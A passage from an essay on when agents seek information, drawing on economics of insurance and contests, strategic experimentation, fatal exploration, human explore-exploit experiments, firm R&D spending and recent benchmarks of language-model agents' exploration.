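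Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) find in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that information can hurt the player who gets it, the other player or both. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, information can't hurt the player who gets it as long as the players start with the same beliefs. So an agent in an all-out conflict has less reason to avoid knowledge than one that depends on others' trust.

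### News that ruins insurance

Information can do harm even when everyone receives it at once. Suppose two traders keep goods in separate warehouses beside a river, and exactly one warehouse will flood. The trader whose warehouse stays dry will have 100 units left, and the other will have 36. Each values *x* units at √*x*, so both dislike risk. Without insurance, each has an expected value of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. If they agree in advance to share what is left equally, each gets 68 units, valued at about 8.25.

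If a forecaster announces, before the traders have made their agreement, which warehouse will flood, the trader whose warehouse is safe no longer has a reason to share. Each trader's expected value before the announcement is therefore back to 8, the same as from 64 units for certain. Each would give up as many as 4 of its 68 units to prevent the announcement.

Hirshleifer (1971) identified this effect in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showing that a community of risk-averse people might pay someone not to reveal the future before they had traded. News that arrives after they have insured themselves does no such harm. Early news may still be useful enough to make up for the lost insurance. If a warning let the unlucky trader rescue more than about six extra units, both traders would want to hear it.

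An agent that values every paperclip equally has no need for insurance, so this effect gives it no reason to avoid news. An agent with a satiable goal might lose a lot from news, because falling short would hurt it much more than having extra would help.

Hirshleifer also found that private knowledge can be too attractive. In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if the state of the world is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 units if it is bad. People can trade claims to corn in either state. A trader who secretly learns that the good state is coming can swap its bad-state claims, which it knows are worthless, for more good-state claims, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If it learns that the bad state is coming, it can make the opposite trade and end up with 200 units instead of 80.

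If everyone learns the news, prices adjust and everybody keeps 200 or 80 units, as they would have without the news. The informed trader's extra corn therefore comes entirely from other people. An agent with trading partners may use a lot of resources to gain knowledge that adds nothing to total output, while a singleton has nobody to profit from in this way.

### Races

Competition can keep the research share high whatever the stakes. In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of contests, each competitor's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. Two equal competitors should each spend a quarter of the prize's value, whether the prize is a thousand paperclips or a trillion. Together they spend half the prize's value, but each has the same 50% chance of winning as if both had spent almost nothing. With ten competitors, total spending rises to 90% of the prize's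 value.

If two competitors each own one planet and the prize is a galaxy, neither has a quarter of the prize to spend, so each should put everything it has into the race. By contrast, when an agent chooses between two factory designs, the share it spends on evidence shrinks rapidly as the stakes rise.

But a race also leaves less time for slow research. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of reaching a decisive technology, the agent has a 35% chance of finishing a ten-year project first and only about a 0.5% chance for a fifty-year one. The rival shortens the agent's effective horizon, just as a yearly risk of destruction would.

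If the agent could finish the ten-year project in five years, its chance of being first would rise from 35% to 59%. An agent with no rival and a billion years ahead of it would gain only five parts in a billion by finishing five years sooner, so the race makes those five years nearly 50 million times as valuable.

An agent in a hurry may skip research that would make its plans better or safer. Suppose an agent would lose a fraction e^(−*t*/100) of the best possible future if it set out after *t* years of research. Without rivals, it should do research for about 1,600 years before expanding into space. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of setting out first and taking everything, the best wait is only nine years, and the agent would set out with a plan that loses 91% of the best possible future.

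The agent can wait longer if it minds its rival's victory less. If that victory would still give the agent half the value of the best possible future, the best wait is about 78 years. Before year 69, the agent's own plan is worth less to it than the rival's victory, so it has no reason to win yet.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, reach a similar conclusion about enmity in a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can save time by skimping on safety. More teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of one another's capabilities can each increase the danger.

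Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in a technology race, but may cut corners on safety to win when they learn they are close. Neither side can know which effect the information will have until they learn it.

An agent ahead of its rivals may have a reason to slow its own research. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom considers a country whose military discoveries leak to its enemies. If leaks limit its lead to one generation of weapons, inventing the next generation sooner doesn't lengthen that lead, and it gives both sides more destructive weapons earlier. The country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping a safe lead. If weapons technology has an upper limit, faster research also brings forward the day when the lead disappears.

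### Waiting for someone else to experiment

When agents can see one another's results, each would prefer the others to do the experimenting. For example, suppose two agents could each run a test that uses 3 units of resources, and the result would be worth 4 units to each of them. A single owner of both agents would run the test once and gain 5 units. But if the agents are separate and only one runs the test, that agent gains 1 unit while the other gains 4.

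If the two must decide at the same moment and can't agree on who should go first, they are in equilibrium when each runs the test with 25% probability, which makes testing and waiting equally good. The chance that neither runs the test is then 56%. With ten agents in the same position, the chance that none does rises to 73%, even though the result would now be worth 40 units in total.

In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) study this problem when agents can experiment repeatedly and learn from one another. They find the same temptation to free-ride, but also an encouragement effect that works against it. An agent that expects others to experiment later has a reason to experiment more now, because doing so makes their results available sooner.

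Encouragement may still leave players experimenting too little. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, find that this happens in every equilibrium in which the players' choices depend only on their current beliefs about the uncertain option. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, is more optimistic about innovation, because shared discoveries in the model speed up the creation of further knowledge. The prospect of better innovations later encourages more exploration now, which can greatly reduce free-riding.

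Agents free-ride on each other's research only when their goals differ. A billion copies of the paperclip maker that all care about the same total number of paperclips have no reason to skip a useful test in the hope that another copy will run it, although they still have to avoid running the same test twice. An agent with many independent competitors might do much less research than a singleton if everyone can copy the results, and much more if the winner takes everything.

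### Experiments that can kill

Learning by trial and error is much riskier when an error can be permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that learn from rewards between 0 and 1. It considers a very strong guarantee that, in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's performance will eventually approach the best possible from its current position.

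They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose access to the means of destroying itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent acting in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever.

Suppose an agent has pressed a red button five times, with poor results. In one possible world that matches everything it has seen so far, the sixth press brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world can't ignore this one, so it has to press the button again. The same reasoning applies after the sixth press, and to every other course of action the agent repeatedly gets the chance to try.

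If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 presses, and no chance of surviving if it presses forever. The guarantee doesn't protect it, because an agent in an inescapable trap is already doing as well as it can from there. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out, because it was too dangerous to try.

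An agent that weighs the danger by its own beliefs needn't try every action. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of ½ in every period. Another action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should try the uncertain action at the start. If it tries again in period 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and it should stop trying.

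At that point, a later attempt would have at most a 1 in 103 chance of succeeding. That chance is too small for the agent in the example, which has an effective horizon of 10 periods, but an agent with a horizon above 102 periods might sensibly try again much later, since it would still risk only one period's income.

The calculation changes if the trial could be fatal. Let the agent's safe income again be ½, and let a trial have a 10% chance of raising it to 1 forever and a probability *q* of destroying the agent. Otherwise, the agent loses one period's income and goes back to its safe method. With an effective horizon of H periods, the trial is worth running if

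*q* < (0.1(H + 1) − 1)/(H − 1).

| Effective horizon (H) | Highest acceptable risk of destruction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% |
| No limit | 10% |

A longer horizon makes the lost period less important, so at first the agent accepts more danger. But it also multiplies the gain from a success and the loss from a disaster. Beyond a certain point these effects cancel out, and no horizon, however long, justifies a risk above 10%. If the agent's safe income were 0.99 instead of ½, the limit would be about 0.1%, because the agent would have much less to gain and nearly twice as much to lose.

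By contrast, the value of making the trial safer grows without limit as the agent's horizon, H, gets longer. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about H/100 periods of safe income, which is a tenth of a period's income when H is 10 and ten million periods' income when H is a billion. A patient agent should therefore do a lot of harmless research, such as calculations and small models, before it runs a dangerous experiment.

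An agent could also learn from someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. But the mentor has to be trustworthy, and an agent investigating something entirely new may not have one.

A small danger can add up over a long search. Suppose each machine design that the paperclip maker tests has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything it has, and the tests are otherwise free. If the agent decides in advance how many designs to test, the best numbers for three distributions of quality are:

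| Quality of designs | Designs worth testing | Chance of surviving the search |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Exponential, average 1 | 84,000 | 92% |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 500,000 | 61% |

None of these numbers depends on the stakes. An agent with a trillion times as much to gain should test the same number of designs, because it also has a trillion times as much to lose. Without the danger, free tests would always be worth running.

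The agent could test more designs if it kept accidents from spreading. If it owned a billion planets and a failed test could destroy only one, the accident would destroy a billionth of what it has. That would work for a reactor that might explode, but not for a self-replicating machine that might escape and put every planet at risk.

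## Do people, firms and AI systems learn more when the horizon or the scale grows?

People who expect to make more choices usually try harder to learn about their options, though they adjust less than an ideal agent would. Large firms do more research than small ones, roughly in proportion to their sales. There is much less evidence on AI agents.

### People with more choices left

In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and his co-authors introduced the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines. One machine pays more on average, but the player doesn't know which. The researchers dictate the first four plays, often three on one machine and one on the other, which leaves the player knowing less about the second. The player then gets either one free choice or six. With six, what the player learns from the first can improve the other five, so the player should pick the less familiar machine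 more often than with only one. They found that people did so, and that their choices also became more random.

Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues repeated the game with 82 students in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020). On their first free choice, the students picked the less familiar machine 51.5% of the time when they had one choice and 54.9% when they had six. This difference is in the predicted direction, but one this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Randomness increased more clearly. When the students had played each machine twice, they picked the one with the lower average 29% of the time with one choice left and 36% with six. An ideal player would not benefit from choosing randomly here, though someone with five chances to correct a mistake also has less reason to be careful.

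The students also answered questions about money, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. Those who discounted the future more showed a smaller increase in information-seeking between the short and long games (a correlation of −0.30). This doesn't support the theory, because the difference came from the short games. Impatience had no correlation with picking the unfamiliar machine when six choices were left, but when only one was left, impatient students picked it more often than patient ones, although the information could no longer help them. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may like risk.

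The questionnaire is a poor test of the theory. At the students' average discount rate, a delay of one minute lowers the value of a reward by about 0.002%, so an ideal player with that rate should play a short game almost exactly as a perfectly patient player would. A better test is to vary how much the future counts within the game. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, did this in a laboratory by varying the discount factor, along with the safe option and players' initial beliefs. People responded to all three in the predicted direction, but typically explored less than is optimal in theory.

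Other researchers have found effects in the same direction with different games. In *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) let people approach or avoid an uncertain prospect. People explored more when they expected to meet the prospect more often in future. Even when they didn't know how many meetings to expect, they explored more for prospects that came up relatively often. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, young people picked apples from trees, some more familiar than others. When they had more apples to pick, they preferred less familiar trees, even though those trees looked worse on average.

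### How much more should they explore?

In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues used a game simple enough for us to calculate the best policy. Each of two machines gives a fixed number of points, from 1 to 5, with every number equally likely. The player sees what one machine gives, then chooses freely between the two machines 1, 2, 5 or 10 times.

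Suppose the known machine gives 4 points and the player has ten choices. Staying with it gives 40 points. The unknown machine gives an average of 3 points on the first try. The player can then use the better machine for the other nine choices, for an average of 4.2 points each. The total is 40.8, so the player should try the unknown machine. With five choices, the totals are 20 for staying and 19.8 for trying, so the player should stay.

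| Free choices | People who tried the unknown machine first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.2% | 60% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 80% |

The 40 people in the analysis explored too much in the shorter games and slightly too little in the longest. Their rate of exploration rose by 4 percentage points when it should have risen by 20. They lost few points as a result, because in the case where the best choice differs between five-choice and ten-choice games, the two options are less than one point apart. People might respond more strongly to a game's length if mistakes were more serious.

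Wang and colleagues ran a similar game with rats, which could visit one of two feeders for drops of sugar water. In the better-controlled comparison, four rats tried the unknown feeder less often when they had six choices left than when they had one, though in theory they should have tried it more often. The researchers tested whether the rats were reacting to how often the rewards changed, and concluded that this alone couldn't explain the result. Rats could still learn the game, and in a version with 15 choices, six rats picked the better feeder 83% of the time by the end. The findings may not generalise from so few animals, but they show that an animal can learn from experience without making good use of its horizon.

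Large stakes affect people less than one might expect. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as ones where the intuitive answer is mistaken. Raising the payment for correct answers a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, made the students take 40% longer to answer but barely improved their performance. If thinking time grew with the square root of the stakes, it would have risen tenfold. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the demand for information, because the students could not buy evidence and extra time does little for someone who is already confident in a wrong answer.

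### Large firms and small ones

Firms differ far more in scale than the games do. Among publicly traded American firms that do some research and development (R&D), a firm with 10% more sales typically spends 10% more on R&D. Clancy and Dyèvre show this in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* by comparing firms in the same industry and year, and they report that economists have found the same pattern since the 1960s.

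Larger firms seem to get less for each dollar of R&D. They obtain fewer patents per dollar, even though they care more about patents. In a survey of more than 40,000 firms, 69% of those with sales above $1 billion rated patents as important, compared with 24% of those with sales below $10 million. In consumer goods, the ratio of new products to existing ones is about half as high at the largest firms as at the smallest, and more than 80% lower when adjusted for how much customers value the new features. But *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) finds that among 12 American drug companies, the larger ones spent less on R&D per approved drug.

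Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, use cost spreading to explain why large firms get less for their R&D money and why they keep spending it anyway. Cost spreading means using one discovery across more sales. In an example from Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives*, a method that saves $1 per car is worth a hundred times as much to a firm that expects to sell a million cars as to one that expects to sell ten thousand.

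A made-up example shows how this can keep R&D proportional to sales. Suppose that each doubling of a firm's R&D budget lowers its costs by another 1% of sales. A firm with sales of $1 billion should then spend about $14 million on R&D, and one with sales of $10 billion should spend about $144 million. The larger firm's extra $130 million lowers its costs by another 3.3% of sales, which saves it $332 million. The same improvement would save the smaller firm only $33 million, much less than the $130 million it would cost. This is the same rule as for an agent whose new designs have exponentially distributed quality, where the amount of search worth doing grows in proportion to the stakes.

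Cost spreading also affects what kind of research a firm should do. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, reason that a firm can sell a new product to new customers, but mostly uses a better production process to make what it already sells. A firm's current size should therefore matter more for research on processes than on products. Clancy adds that process improvements are harder for outsiders to see, which may be one reason large firms appear less inventive.

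Size may matter most for whether a firm does any research at all. In *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, Cohen, Levin and Mowery found that larger business units were more likely to do R&D, but that among units that did some, size had no effect on R&D as a share of sales. The size of the unit and of its parent firm together explained less than 1% of the variation in that share. This fits the idea that research has a fixed cost, so an agent does none until its stakes reach a certain level.

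The constant share of sales that firms spend on R&D counts against the idea that their research is mostly a matter of choosing among a few known options, because the share should then fall steeply as firms grow. But several mechanisms could keep it constant. Successful research makes firms larger, so research could be driving size. Ceccagnoli's *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort* finds signs in a 1994 survey that the two determine each other. Firms also compete, and in the standard model of a contest, equal rivals each spend a fixed fraction of the prize, however large it is. The share would also stay constant if firms habitually set their R&D budgets at a fixed percentage of sales, without calculating what the research is worth.

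### Managers with a reason to hurry

A firm's research also depends on how far ahead its managers look. We can't learn much by comparing patient managers with impatient ones, because firms with good long-term projects may hire patient managers. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) reduces this problem by using the dates when chief executives' shares vest. Chief executives receive part of their pay in shares that they can't sell until they vest, so an executive whose shares are about to vest has a reason to care about this quarter's share price. Boards usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the firm's current opportunities.

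When the value of vesting shares was one standard deviation higher, growth in R&D plus net capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the firm's assets a year, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. The result held when the researchers counted only shares granted at least two years earlier, which makes it less likely that boards had timed the vesting dates to match a decline in opportunities. Ladika and Sautner, whose study Edmans and colleagues discuss, examined a different cause of early vesting, a change in accounting rules that led some firms to let options vest sooner. Investment at those firms then fell.

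Together these studies make a fairly good case that shorter horizons cause managers to invest less. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) points out that it is much harder to show that the cuts are mistakes. Some of the cancelled projects may have been wasteful. That matters a great deal to shareholders but less here, since a manager who cancels a wasteful project because of the share price is still responding to a shorter horizon. A more relevant weakness is that capital spending fell as well as R&D. Managers with shorter horizons seem to cut anything that pays off late, whether or not it produces knowledge.

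### AI agents with a budget

Experiments on AI agents could be much cleaner, because researchers can run the same agent thousands of times and change only one number. *UltraHorizon* (2025) compared agents that could stop at any time with agents that had to take a fixed number of steps, and found that some language models stopped exploring too early. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave language models different step limits in several search tasks. Simple strategies that explored first and then used the best option did better than the models on every task and at every step limit.

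One of these tasks was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. Models often settled early on a nearby hill and used most of their remaining steps around it. The detailed analysis looked at Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and results like these soon become outdated. Later in 2026, in the TasteVal tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Neither result shows how an agent responds when it has longer to use what it learns. In a search for the highest point, extra steps can only be used to look, so the agent gives up nothing by looking.

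*VRL-Bench* (2026) comes closer, because its method gives a language model the number of trials remaining and has it divide them between exploring and using what it knows. With five trials left in a shopping task, the model assigned three to a different skin-care product and two to rechecking the options for the current one. The plan looks sensible, but it is one example, and there is no calculated best plan to compare it with.

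*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests an agent on a task where getting information has realistic drawbacks. The agent has to find the cheapest supplier that can deliver by a deadline it hasn't been told. It can search documents, do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, or interrupt a busy person to ask. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carries out every step, but a separate policy decides when to search, work or ask, so the experiment tests that policy and not how the model itself would choose.

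None of these studies both isolates the effect of the horizon, the stakes or the price of information on how much an agent chooses to learn and compares that choice with the optimum. A simple experiment could do this with the odds from the two factory designs, a 60% chance that the first of two suppliers is better and a report that is right 80% of the time. If choosing the better supplier is worth 10 points per order and the report costs 20 points, the agent should buy the report when it has more than ten orders to place.

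If each order is worth 100 points instead, the agent should buy the report whenever there is more than one order. If the researchers multiply both the value of an order and the price of the report by ten, its decision shouldn't change. This would show whether the agent is weighing the benefit against the price or just reacting to large numbers.

### Would any goal do?

The claim about instrumental convergence covers agents with almost any final goal, and people are a narrow sample of such agents. They are often curious about things that are of no use to them. A constant level of curiosity can't explain why they explore more when they have more choices left, since it would raise exploration equally in short and long games, but it could explain why they explored too much in the shorter games. People may also have evolved or learned a habit of exploring at the start of anything that looks long,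 because doing so usually helped.

Firms have something closer to a single goal, but competitors, tax rules and investors who can sell their shares all affect how they pursue it. Language models learn from human writing, in which people with a lot at stake tend to gather information before they act, so a model might copy the behaviour without having any use for the information. This problem is especially clear for Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests it on the Horizon Task, but if Centaur explored more with six choices left than with one, that would mostly show how well it imitates people.

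The experiments on people support the predicted direction but can't establish how fast the demand for information grows. In Wang and colleagues' game, one look at the unknown machine reveals everything, so a player with a thousand choices would need no more looks than a player with ten. The share of choices used for learning therefore has to fall as the game gets longer, whatever the player wants. To distinguish logarithmic growth from square-root or proportional growth, researchers would need games in which players can keep gathering useful evidence, with horizons that vary by a factor of thousands.

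The firm data cover a wide range of sizes and suggest that research spending grows roughly in proportion to sales. But every firm in the data has rivals, and most vesting schedules run for three to five years. An agent with no rivals and a billion years ahead of it is far outside these conditions, so we can't infer from the firm data what share of its resources it would spend on research.

AI agents may eventually provide the best test of whether the goal matters, because researchers can give them goals that no person or firm has. They could train one agent to maximise a shop's profit and another to collect as many blue tiles as possible, with the same odds, prices and number of decisions. If both agents bought the same amount of information, and bought more as the number of decisions grew, that would be direct evidence that the demand came from the structure of the problem. Training the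 agents from scratch on rewards alone would also ensure that they had not copied this behaviour from human writing.
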